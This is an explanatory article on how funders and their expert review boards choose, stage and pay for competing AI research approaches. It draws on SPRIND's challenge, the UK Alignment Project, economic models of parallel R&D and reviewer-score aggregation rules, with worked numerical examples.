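# Expert review boards for parallel AI research programmes

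## What these boards do and why funders back several approaches at once

A research funder sometimes wants a single result and sees several approaches to it that cannot be combined. Each approach has capable people working on it and depends on a technical assumption that nobody has tested at full scale, and the funder cannot reliably predict which will work. Some government agencies, companies and charities respond with a parallel programme, which funds several approaches to one goal at the same time. They then have to judge work that differs in method, cost and pace, often in a field where their own staff are not the leading specialists. To do this, they appoint a review board, a standing group of experts that judges competing research for a funder. Funders may call this group a jury, panel, committee or advisory board, but the name does not reliably indicate how much power its members hold.

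Chips for AI inference, the computing done each time someone uses a trained model, are a current example of the funder's difficulty. FrenchWeb's *OLIX, FRACTILE, ETCHED* describes three start-ups betting on different designs. Olix relies on fast on-chip memory and on photonics, which uses light to carry data. Fractile brings memory and calculation closer together, and Etched builds chips solely for the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Investors had put more than $1.5 billion into the three companies while Olix was still designing its first chip and Etched was still validating its own. A buyer who wants cheap, fast inference in 2028 cannot tell which design to choose from the companies' announcements because, as FrenchWeb remarked, firms in this sector sometimes describe a promising simulation, a working chip and a rack in production use with the same enthusiasm.

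Quantum computing presents the same difficulty on a larger budget. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department signed nine letters of intent, worth $2.013 billion, with two quantum foundries and seven quantum-computing companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing* (2026). Between them, the companies are building machines from neutral atoms, silicon spins, superconducting circuits, photons and trapped ions, which a department official called "a portfolio approach". The case for spreading the money depends on these approaches facing different obstacles. Superconducting machines must run close to absolute zero and so need large-scale refrigeration, while neutral-atom machines need complex laser systems. If the refrigeration problem proves intractable, the neutral-atom approach is no worse off. But if all five approaches share a weakness that nobody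 has noticed, backing all of them protects the funder much less than it seems to.

### Three current programmes in AI

SPRIND, the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, is putting €125 million into its Next Frontier AI Challenge, which aims to turn untested ideas into up to three European AI companies that can compete with American and Chinese ones (SPRIND, 2026). A jury of ten researchers, founders and investors judges the teams, though SPRIND has described the jury's role sometimes as assisting and sometimes as deciding.

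The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project. This international fund of over £27 million supports research into making AI systems act reliably as people intend. The experts on its advisory board "guide the direction and research focus" of the project.

The UK government has also promised £150 million for novel inference chips that outperform the best now available (*A decisive shift to power British AI*). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) awards the money itself, and the government named no separate board to certify the chips when it announced the funding.

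These funders do not all back several approaches for the same reason. SPRIND does so mainly because it does not know what the next paradigm in AI will be. Jano Costard, who heads its challenges, said "that question is still open". The ten teams SPRIND chose are working on ideas that include AI models for robots, systems that go on learning while in use, the automation of scientific discovery, and a model trained on the internal weights of other neural networks. Funding the teams in parallel also saves time. Each team has about seven months before its first review, so trying the ten ideas one after another at that pace would take almost six years, and the leading companies would have moved on long before then.

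The approaches at the Alignment Project complement each other as much as they compete. The UK AI Security Institute expects progress to need contributions from fields as far apart as cognitive science and information theory, and its advisors reflect that range. Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, both computer scientists, favour work that seeks provable guarantees of alignment, while Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist, argues that the study of human intelligence offers essential insights. DSIT can also use several winners at once. Its *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for organisations willing to host a new national supercomputer, describes a machine with a core of established hardware and several modules of specialised inference hardware.

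How a board should choose depends on what the funder wants. A board looking for one winner can rank the teams and start from the top. If the funder wants a mix, the board also has to ask what each proposal would add to those already in the programme, and it may be right to pass over the second-best proposal because it closely resembles the best.

### Directors, stage reviews and milestones

Two common ways to run a parallel programme are to use a review board or to appoint a programme director, one person with authority to choose, change and stop projects. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made the director model famous, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted a version of it. A director can act without waiting for a meeting and is personally accountable for the result. A board covers more fields than any one person can, which matters a lot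 when the competing approaches come from different disciplines, but its members have other jobs and meet only occasionally. A funder can also use both, with a director in charge and a board to challenge the director's choices.

Boards and directors both need set times to judge a team's work. In a scheduled stage review, reviewers compare the work with the team's milestones, which are results the funder and the team agreed on in advance. After the review, the team continues, changes course or loses funding.

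A team can meet some good milestones by showing that its own idea does not work, though a jury might then stop funding it. For example, SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), a presentation for applicants, lists as a second-stage milestone that a team should have "validated or falsified" its claims about how its approach behaves at larger scale. Other milestones concern the organisation more than the science, including controls on spending, partnerships for the long-term purchase of computing power, and conversations with corporate research departments. A jury using this list judges a young company as well as its idea, and a badly run team may have a sound idea.

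### The four jobs of a review board

Funders give review boards four kinds of work. Few boards do all four, and a board that does one well may not do the others well.

When a board chooses teams, it has little to go on except proposals, interviews and track records, so its choice is a forecast. It often works at the end of a longer process. The UK AI Security Institute received over 300 applications for a grant round on protecting societal systems and critical infrastructure into which organisations are introducing AI. More than 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the 82, and 20 projects received up to £200,000 each. An unusual idea that the first reviewers disliked would not have reached the panel.

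Approaches that differ widely are harder to choose between because they have no test in common. SPRIND dealt with this by requiring every applicant to present an approach promising at least a tenfold improvement on at least one essential measure, such as data efficiency or energy consumption. The jury can use this threshold to exclude small improvements, but it must still decide how to weigh one team's tenfold saving in energy against another's tenfold saving in data.

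**Judging progress.** Once teams are at work, the board assesses what they have done and what their results imply for the next stage. This should be easier than choosing from proposals, though sometimes only slightly. Early results from a new approach are often worse than those of the mature technology it is meant to replace, and reviewers have to decide whether the gap is closing.

Review boards report impediments, which are obstacles outside the research idea, such as missing computing power, data, staff or contracts. The UK government calls lack of access to computing power a potentially "serious bottleneck" for AI developers. A reviewer who sees only that a team has missed its milestone may blame the idea when the cause was a six-month wait for processors. A board that follows many teams is well placed to notice when several are waiting for the same thing and to tell the funder, who may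 be able to supply it.

Funders are less likely to write down this job than the other three. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* page assigns evaluation and selection to the jury, and describes coaching and introductions to experts as support from SPRIND itself. The Alignment Project combines its grants with access to computing infrastructure and mentoring from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. This kind of help meets the needs a funder has foreseen, but somebody has to keep asking the teams to find out what else they need.

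Experts can help set the terms of an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a stated specification. They help write the specification before the promise is made, and later test whether a given product meets it. Writing the specification requires a sense of what is possible and what would be useful. If the target is too low, the funder buys something that firms would have built anyway, and if it is too high, no firm tries to meet it.

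### Bodies that advise, decide and certify

An advisory body gives an opinion, which the funder can ignore. A deciding body's vote binds the funder, so if its members vote to stop a team, the funder must stop paying for that team's work. A certifying body only determines whether a product meets the specification. If it does, the contract requires the funder to pay. The certifying body's members don't judge whether the product was worth buying, because the funder decided that when it promised to pay.

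It can be hard to tell whether a board advises or decides. SPRIND states on its challenge page that the jury "assists SPRIND in evaluating and selecting teams". But it told applicants in a presentation that the jury "makes go / pivot / stop decisions", and it reported in a July 2026 press release that the jury had selected the ten teams. All three statements could be true if the jury votes and SPRIND, which signs the contracts, has so far followed the vote. The difference would matter if SPRIND disagreed with its jury, or if a team that had just lost its funding wanted to know whom to appeal to.

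Certification is a separate job from administration, though the two are easily confused. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, launched an advance market commitment for low-carbon concrete in November 2025. A notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026), describes a contract for an interim scheme administrator, whose supporting work includes insurance and dealing with investors. Someone must still establish that a given concrete meets the specification, and producers will trust the answer more if it comes from a body with no stake in whether they pass.

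### Paying for effort and paying for results

Funders can pay for effort or for results, and the choice largely determines which of the four jobs a board will have. A grant pays for effort. The team keeps the money even if the idea fails, so the funder carries the technical risk. The important judgement comes at the start, when there is the least evidence to go on.

Prizes and advance market commitments pay for results. A prize usually pays once, for a demonstration, while an advance market commitment gives the successful firm a customer for its product. The UK's autumn 2026 Budget included £15 million for an AI Challenge Prize, focused at first on healthcare, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Under both arrangements, the teams and their investors carry the risk until a team succeeds, and experts define and measure success instead of predicting who will achieve it.

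Grants suit work whose outcome nobody can specify in advance, or whose teams could not otherwise afford to start. Prizes and advance market commitments are better suited to cases where the funder can describe and test the result it wants, and teams can raise the money to reach it.

Many programmes pay for both effort and results. SPRIND calls its challenge a competition, but it pays teams at the start of each stage and says the money is available within days of selection. It therefore pays for effort within a stage, and results determine who gets the next, larger sum. The UK government is doing something similar for chips with two separate budgets. Its promise to buy is of little use to a company that will run out of money before it has a chip to sell. Alongside that promise, the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) provides £120 million for hardware innovation, including early-stage grants and help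 with prototypes.

### A short record in AI

Boards of this kind are recent in AI, and the three main cases have produced few outcomes. SPRIND's jury is due to hold its first stage review in February 2027. DSIT still described its chip commitment as "upcoming" at the end of July 2026. Much of the evidence on how well expert boards choose, stop and reward research therefore comes from medicine, energy and defence, where funders have used panels, staged contracts and purchase promises for far longer. That evidence needs some care when applied to AI, because a new drug or aircraft component can take many years to produce a result a board can judge, while SPRIND's jury will be judging seven months of work.

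## How many approaches to fund, and how to spread the money

The standard argument for funding several approaches at once comes from military aircraft development. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) worked out how many competing projects the Air Force should start when it wanted a new system. He reasoned, there and in a 1961 article that developed the argument, that early design work is cheap and informative, so the buyer should start several designs, compare them and drop most before the expensive phase.

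### Nelson's fighter aircraft

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out and extends a simple example from Nelson's 1961 article. An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. Building and flying a prototype of each costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good.

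If the air force builds one prototype, it can expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. A second prototype costs another $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. A poor design costs $50 million more to finish than a good one, so reducing that risk saves $12 million on average. Two prototypes are therefore cheaper than one, and they are also faster. Beyond two, each extra prototype saves time but raises the expected cost. Nelson found that three was the best number if each month of delay cost the air force $1 million.

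| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

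Scherer added the plan in the last row, which Nelson had left out. In this plan, the air force builds a second prototype only if the first turns out poor. It is the cheapest plan before counting the cost of delay.

The example also shows when the argument fails. The second prototype saves $12 million in finishing costs and 7.2 months of waiting, so at $1 million a month it is worth at most $19.2 million. If prototypes cost $30 million each, the air force should build only one. The argument also fails if test flights cannot separate good designs from poor ones. The air force would then have to pick one of its two prototypes at random, with the same 40% chance of a good design as before, and would have wasted the money it spent on the second. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* therefore recommends parallel work where early stages can reduce uncertainty substantially. The argument fails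 for both reasons when an approach to AI shows its advantage only in a full-scale training run, because that run is expensive and a cheaper test would not reveal the advantage.

Besides providing better information, running approaches side by side keeps options open and hedges against an unsatisfactory result (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969, *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*). The hedge is weaker if the approaches are likely to fail together.

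### The chance that at least one approach works

Suppose a funder backs n approaches, each with probability p of success, and the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each approach has a 10% chance of succeeding, funding three gives a 27% chance of at least one success, and funding ten gives 65%. Each additional approach helps less than the one before. The first adds ten percentage points and the tenth adds about four. It takes 22 approaches to reach 90%.

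The funder should stop adding approaches when the next one costs more than it is expected to bring in. If a success is worth €100 million, however many teams achieve it, and each approach costs €4 million, the ninth approach is just worth funding but the tenth is not. If the success is worth €200 million, the funder should back 16. Scherer used a fuller model and also concluded that a funder should run more approaches when the result is more valuable.

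These figures change a lot if the approaches have a weakness in common. Suppose that all ten depend on one technical assumption, which is false half the time. When it holds, each approach succeeds 20% of the time. Each approach taken alone still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 45%

With three approaches, the shared assumption lowers the programme's chance of success only slightly, from 27% to 24%. With ten, it lowers the chance by 20 percentage points, and adding more approaches that rely on the same assumption can never raise the chance above 50%. If each approach costs €4 million and a success is worth €100 million, the shared assumption reduces the number of approaches the funder should back from nine to five.

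Failures can also be related in a way that helps the funder. Suppose ten approaches each have a 10% chance of success. Funding all ten guarantees success if exactly one of them must be right, but is no better than funding one if they all succeed or fail together. The programme's chance of success can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how the approaches are related, and a board that scores each proposal separately will miss this difference.

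A board should therefore look for approaches that could fail for different reasons. Differences in method, discipline or country matter only if they lead to different causes of failure. Two chip companies with different designs may both depend on the same factory, or on customers continuing to use transformers. In the example above, an eleventh approach that relies on the shared assumption adds about one percentage point to the programme's chance of success. An approach that doesn't rely on it would add as much even if it had only a 2% chance of working. A board could reasonably fund that approach ahead of a proposal that every reviewer scored higher.

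One practical method is to list the assumptions each approach depends on and compare the lists. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this idea to AI safety by checking seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. Developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection in case one fails, but using several techniques would give no extra protection if they all failed under the same conditions.

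Investors have the same problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) considers a fund with 40 investments, each with a 4% chance of becoming a unicorn, a start-up worth at least $1 billion. If the investments were independent, the fund would have an 80% chance of at least one unicorn. But companies in the same sector tend to succeed or fail together, so the usual advice is to spread the money across sectors. A fund that does this still carries extra risk if its companies come from the same places or have similar founders.

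### How boards and rivals reduce variety

A board can create the correlation itself. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026), an analysis by a venture investor, describes eight people looking for a prize in one of 16 boxes. Each person gets a private clue that names the right box 20% of the time. If they all follow their own clues, the group finds the prize 83% of the time, which is the formula above with p = 0.2 and n = 8. If they pool their clues and all open the box the combined clues favour most, they find it only 38% of the time, even though that box is more likely to be right than the one named by any single clue. They would do better to ignore the clues and open eight different boxes, which succeeds 50% of the time.

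The searchers do best when they pool their clues and open the eight likeliest boxes, which gives them an 86% chance of success. Opening only the four likeliest gives 67%. Nakajima's model is highly simplified, and the paradox disappears when evidence is plentiful, because the likeliest box is then nearly always the right one. But a review panel might still lose much of its coverage in the same way if it agreed on the most promising approach and filled the programme with variations on it, even though no board would fund the same team eight times. Scherer also warned that an organisation running several trials may favour certain broad technical approaches.

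Leaving the choice to the researchers doesn't solve the problem. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) tentatively concluded that competing research teams choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two firms each choose a project from the same range. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produces it takes the whole reward. If a firm moves to a less similar project, one firm is more likely to succeed where the other fails. Society gains from this, but part of the gain goes to the rival, so the firm gives that gain too little weight.

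The approach that gives a firm the best chance of winning can be less valuable to society. In a hypothetical case, a rival has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If the firm copies the rival's general approach, it also has a 30% chance, but both succeed 25% of the time and the firm succeeds alone only 5% of the time. If it tries something unrelated, it has a 16% chance and succeeds alone about 11% of the time. When both succeed, each is equally likely to finish first and win. The firm therefore wins 17.5% of the time with the similar approach and 13.6% with the unrelated one, so it chooses the similar one. But the unrelated approach is more than twice as valuable to society, because it raises the chance that someone solves the problem by about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for the similar one.

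Dasgupta and Maskin's result depends on strong assumptions, including that the two firms are mirror images of each other and, in the main model, that unusual projects cost more. They also found that competition leads firms to spend too much on research and, in many cases, to take too much risk. A funder that chooses the whole set of projects can correct for the bunching, but it may bring the problem back if it pays only the leading teams, since each team will want to work on whatever the board seems to favour. Nakajima found that splitting the prize among everyone who opens the right box raises the group's chance of finding it from 38% to only 60%. Paying searchers only when they find the prize alone can restore the full 86%. A board could apply this idea by crediting teams for results that no other team in the programme was likely to produce.

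### Trying approaches one after another

A funder in no hurry can try one approach, look at the result and then decide whether to pay for another. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order in which to do this. He compared each option to a closed box. Opening it costs c and reveals a reward x, and the searcher can open as many boxes as she likes but keeps only the best reward. If there is no delay in learning what is inside, each box has a reservation value z, which solves

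c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box's reward would exceed z, counting any shortfall as zero. So a searcher who already holds a reward of z would gain nothing, on average, by paying to open the box. She should open boxes in descending order of z, and stop when she holds a reward larger than the z of every box still closed.

Weitzman's own example, simplified here by leaving out interest and delay, has a surprising answer. A firm wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either of two processes. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha looks much better, with an average gain of 62.5 after costs, against 28 for omega. Their reservation values point the other way:

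- Alpha: 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 70. The possible saving of 55 is below z and drops out.
- Omega: 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z = 140.

The firm should start with omega, because it can avoid paying for alpha if omega works and can still turn to alpha if omega fails. This order is worth 78 on average, against 75 for starting with alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work on Weitzman's problem, explains that opening the safer box first (here, alpha) doesn't help a searcher decide what to do next, because she will open the riskier one whatever she finds. The advantage can be small. With interest at 10% and realistic delays, Weitzman's figures were 56.3 for starting with omega and 55.9 for starting with alpha.

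The rule is simpler if every approach aims at the same result. The funder should start with the approach that has the highest chance of success per euro. For example, it should fund an approach with a 10% chance of success that costs €1 million before one with a 30% chance that costs €5 million.

Weitzman warned that his rule does not extend easily to other situations. It assumes that the searcher can open every box. A firm that could afford to develop only one process, for example, should choose alpha. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the order and the stopping point can change if the searcher may take a box without first looking inside, as a funder does when it adopts a technology without a trial. The rule also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. When it does, Weitzman thought it plausible that the searcher should favour the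 box from which she would learn most about the rest. For the ten approaches that depend on one assumption, this suggests paying first for a cheap test of that assumption, since a bad result would save the cost of all ten.

A board would also need to estimate each approach's chance of success, and there is some reason to doubt that funders can do this precisely. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) examines which topics eight research funders had supported before anyone knew how the topics would turn out. Of all the candidate topics, 20.2% later became what the study calls champions, compared with 20.8% of those funded by the US National Institutes of Health and 27.0% of those funded by the European Commission. Only the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic funder, had a rate more than 1.5 times the overall one, at 34.8%, but its sample was by far the smallest and it also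 backed more failures than average. Large public funders support so many topics that their results are bound to be close to the overall rate, so these figures are little evidence of how well a panel ranks a short list. They do suggest that a board should not drop approaches because of small differences in their estimated chances.

### Why urgency favours parallel work

Trying approaches in turn saves money because the funder can stop early, but it takes longer. Developing alpha and omega together would be worth 75 on average to Weitzman's firm, 3 less than starting with omega, because the firm would sometimes pay for alpha without needing it. Alpha takes one period to develop and omega takes two, so developing them together takes two periods. Starting with omega takes three periods in four cases out of five. If each period of delay costs the firm between 3.75 and 12.5, it should develop both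 at once. If delay costs more than that, it should develop alpha alone, so extreme urgency can favour a single quick approach.

In Nelson's aircraft example, building two prototypes at the same time is better than building up to three one after another once delay costs more than about $500,000 a month. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of funding several approaches at once because there was too little time to try them one by one.

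Funders can also combine parallel and sequential work by starting a batch of approaches and launching a second batch only if the first fails. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for cheap experiments with a 1% chance of success each. For one level of benefits, the best single-batch plan ran 108 experiments at once and had a 66% chance of success. The best two-batch plan ran up to 174 experiments and had an 83% chance, but took 1.42 years on average instead of 1 year. A second batch made the programme substantially more profitable, but a third or fourth added little.

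Scherer found that trying approaches in turn is more attractive when the result of one project improves the chances of the next. Parallel work benefits if teams can learn from one another while they are working. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), a small experiment with AI agents, three automated laboratories working in parallel improved faster than one working alone. But they produced 120 papers to reach 79.8% accuracy, while the single laboratory reached 78.2% with 40. The parallel laboratories sometimes ran similar experiments before they could see one another's results.

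### Successive halving as a model for down-selection

Many programmes start with a broad field and then use down-selection, cutting the number of funded teams at each stage and giving the survivors more money. SPRIND's challenge works this way. Computer scientists have studied a similar procedure, called successive halving, as part of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player with a limited budget must find the best of several slot machines, or "arms". Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) analysed it in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* as a way to find good settings for machine-learning models without training every candidate to the end.

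The procedure needs three inputs: a total budget, a list of options, and a way to score each option after any amount of work on it. It then runs as follows.

1. Divide the budget equally between the rounds. The number of rounds is log₂ n for n options, rounded up.
2. Share the round's money equally among the options still in the running.
3. Score them and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one is left.

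With eight teams and €24 million, there are three rounds of €8 million each.

| Round | Teams | Money for each team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | €1 million |
| 2 | 4 | €2 million |
| 3 | 2 | €4 million |

The winner receives €7 million in total, compared with €3 million per team under an equal split. The funder can make harsher cuts, and *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2021) notes that practitioners usually keep the best half or third.

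Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that the procedure always finds the best option if the budget is large enough. The budget needed depends on how quickly early scores settle towards their final values and how close the competitors are. Early scores are reliable for comparing the best option with a competitor once each score is within half the final gap between the two of its own final value. Clear losers therefore need little testing, and most of the money can go to telling close competitors apart. In their experiments on machine-learning models, the procedure typically matched the accuracy of baseline methods about ten times faster.

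This guarantee is less useful to a board with only a few teams. Jamieson and Talwalkar also calculated a budget large enough to give the same guarantee when every option is funded equally to the end. By their formulas, successive halving needs a larger budget than equal funding to secure the guarantee with 20 options or fewer. It may still do well with less, but the theorem does not show that it would save money for a funder with ten teams.

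The procedure has a separate guarantee for scores that vary by chance. According to *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025), Karnin, who proposed the procedure in 2013, proved it almost optimal in that case. With budget T and K options, even the best possible method has roughly an exp(−T/(H log K)) chance of picking the wrong option, where H measures how hard the options are to tell apart. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) notes that the near-optimality result applies when all the scores are equally noisy, and extends the procedure to cases where they are not.

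Most of these assumptions don't hold for research programmes. Successive halving needs a single score for every option, which a board comparing unlike approaches does not have. It also assumes that an option's results don't depend on how the funder makes its cuts. This is true of machine-learning settings, but researchers know when their review is coming and can work towards a good result on the day. Doubling the money doubles the number of training steps, but it rarely doubles a research team's progress, especially if the team has to hire people first.

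Slow starters are the most serious problem. Jamieson and Talwalkar assumed that every score eventually settles, but not how soon, so a funder can never be sure it has kept the best option. A new approach may do worse than its rivals for two years before overtaking them, and successive halving would drop it in the first round. Computer scientists who suspect this has happened can restart the search with a larger budget, but a funder often can't, because the team it dropped may have taken other jobs. When early results are a poor guide to later ones, a funder therefore has good reason to drop fewer approaches in the first round, even though this leaves less money for each survivor.

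## How a panel chooses the first teams

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted applications to its Alignment Project for six weeks from 30 July 2025. Researchers at universities, start-ups and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply, typically for between £50,000 and £1 million. AISI has published most of the steps between application and award, but not the rule its final panel used to decide.

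### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants began with an expression of interest, a short proposal that AISI used to decide who should write a full one. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant earlier pieces of work. After checking that they were eligible, AISI judged each proposal on five criteria:

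- Relevance: it addresses a well-defined problem within the project's research priorities.
- Feasibility: the team could realistically finish the work with the time and money requested.
- Innovation: it goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
- Actionability: it would produce something that developers or policymakers could use.
- Team: the researchers have the expertise and track record to do the work, and the budget is reasonable.

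These criteria can conflict. A proposal far from existing work is likely to do well on innovation and badly on feasibility. AISI wanted to attract people who had never worked on alignment, but such applicants had no track record in it. The guidance gives no weights for the criteria, so reviewers had to settle these conflicts themselves. All five criteria apply to one proposal at a time, so none covers how much the proposals overlap.

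AISI shortlisted 101 proposals from more than 800. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor, an expert AISI assigned to it. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the sponsor helped with the budget, the plan of work and the "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to the result the team wanted. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment, since a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal may find it hard to judge. AISI's *How to apply* says that each funder in the coalition behind the project could also score applications by its own criteria.

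In February 2026, AISI announced grants for 60 projects. About 13% of applicants reached the shortlist, and 59% of those received a grant. About 19 in 20 rejections therefore came at the first stage, when reviewers had seen only 1,200 words and a list of earlier work. AISI had planned to send out first-stage results one week after the deadline. At that stage, a team with an unfamiliar idea had no sponsor to help explain it.

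By the time AISI announced the grants, the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and said its money would not influence the selection. Applications came from 42 countries and the successful projects from eight, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

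AISI said in February that a second round would open in the summer, and the project's website still gave that date in March. By mid-August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described another such programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes. According to techUK, the autumn Budget gave AISI another £120 million, so the institute as a whole was not losing money. The delay affects the mix of research as well as the applicants who were waiting, because a second round would have let AISI look at the 60 projects together and seek out approaches that the first round had missed.

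### Ways to combine reviewers' scores

AISI used expert reviewers and what it called a moderation board to assess the full applications. It has not said how the board combined the reviewers' opinions, but the method can change who wins. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of ten. Proposal A gets five 7s, and proposal B gets 10, 10, 5, 4 and 4. A wins if the board ranks proposals by average score (7 against 6.6), but B wins if it ranks them by their highest score.

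| Rule | Proposal A | Proposal B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6.6 | A |
| Median (the middle score) | 7 | 5 | A |
| Mean without the highest and lowest scores | 7 | 6.3 | A |
| Champion rule (the highest score) | 7 | 10 | B |

The mean uses all the scores, but one hostile reviewer can overturn the result. If a single reviewer lowers A's score from 7 to 1, A's mean falls to 5.8 and B wins, while A's median stays at 7. The median protects a proposal from an unfair low score, but it ignores how enthusiastic B's supporters are. B's median would be the same if they had given it 6 instead of 10.

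In a consensus meeting, the reviewers discuss their scores and agree on a decision. The result for B then depends on why they disagreed. A reviewer who gave it a 4 might have found a mistake in the method, in which case those who missed it should lower their scores. Or the two who gave it a 10 might be the only ones who know the field. A meeting can reveal these reasons, which no formula can, but the most confident person might also decide the outcome. Without a strong argument on either side, A is easier to agree on because nobody dislikes it.

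Under a champion rule, a proposal needs only one strong supporter to be funded. A coalition of funders can end up with this rule without formally adopting it. If each member of the Alignment Project's coalition scored the proposals separately and paid for its own favourites, a proposal would need to impress only one of more than a dozen funders.

### When only the best result matters

The choice between A and B also depends on how many projects the funder can support. Suppose the funder will use only the best result, and each reviewer's score is an equally likely outcome. A always produces a result worth 7. B has a 40% chance of producing one worth 10, a 20% chance of one worth 5 and a 40% chance of one worth 4.

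With money for one project, the funder should choose A, since B is worth only 6.6 on average. With money for two, and assuming that projects succeed or fail independently, the best result is worth on average:

- 7 if both projects are like A
- 8.0 if both are like B
- 8.2 if there is one of each

A second safe project adds nothing. B adds a chance of a 10, and if it goes badly the funder still has A's result. With money for five, one project like A and four like B would give an average best result of 9.6, compared with 7 for five projects like A. The mean is therefore the right rule for a single grant. The champion rule suits most places in a larger programme where only the best result counts, though the funder may want to keep one place for a safe choice.

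This argument depends on why the reviewers disagree. It holds if B is a gamble and their scores reflect the ways it could turn out. If two reviewers have misunderstood B, it does not have a 40% chance of an outstanding result, and the funder should not pay for it.

Champions can be wrong. Suppose each reviewer mistakenly gives a mediocre proposal a 10 one time in 20. With five reviewers, 23% of mediocre proposals would get at least one champion, and with ten reviewers 40% would. Adding reviewers therefore makes the champion rule easier to pass by luck, even though it makes the mean more reliable. A funder can instead require two champions, which with five reviewers cuts the share of mediocre proposals that pass from 23% to about 2%. B would still pass. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which may not be true of two people trained in the same school of thought.

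Champions can also be partisan. A reviewer might support a former student or her own line of research, and if her vote alone can decide the outcome, she has a reason to exaggerate. Funders can limit this by giving each reviewer only one or two deciding votes and asking for a written case that colleagues can challenge.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly for work on AI safety, lets its evaluators direct a share of the money instead of voting. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators, called recommenders, advised a single funder, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The S in S-Process stands for simulation.

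Recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do, which economists call marginal utility, instead of giving each application a score. In a simplified example, a recommender has $300,000 to direct. She thinks the first $100,000 for project X would be worth 10, the second 6 and the third 2. For project Y, her estimates are 7, 5 and 4. She pays for the most valuable uses first, so X gets $200,000 and Y gets $100,000. A score out of ten would show which project she preferred, but not how to divide the money.

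Tallinn also enters figures for how much he values deferring to each recommender. Software uses both sets of figures to simulate many ways of delegating the decisions. The recommenders revise their estimates as they talk to one another, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. The recommenders worked in three tracks. An applicant's total is the sum of the three tracks' recommendations and that of an artificial "mean recommender", which the fund creates by averaging all twelve sets of estimates.

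Recommendations in the 2025 round totalled $34.33 million, and some of the largest came mostly from one source. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, was recommended $1,607,000, mostly as a pledge to match donations it still had to raise. The three recommenders in the Freedom track provided $1,561,000 of this, and the mean recommender provided nothing. For FAR AI, another safety group, the mean recommender provided $676,000 out of $919,000. A zero from the mean recommender doesn't necessarily show that the other recommenders thought badly of a project, because extra money does less good once someone else has funded it.

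The process therefore gives champions some of the influence they have under a champion rule, but a recommender who directs money to her favourite has less left for her second choice. A minority opinion also counts only as far as the funder trusts the people who hold it. The Freedom track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million, although the fund had expected $2–4 million. The three in the Fairness track directed $1.8 million.

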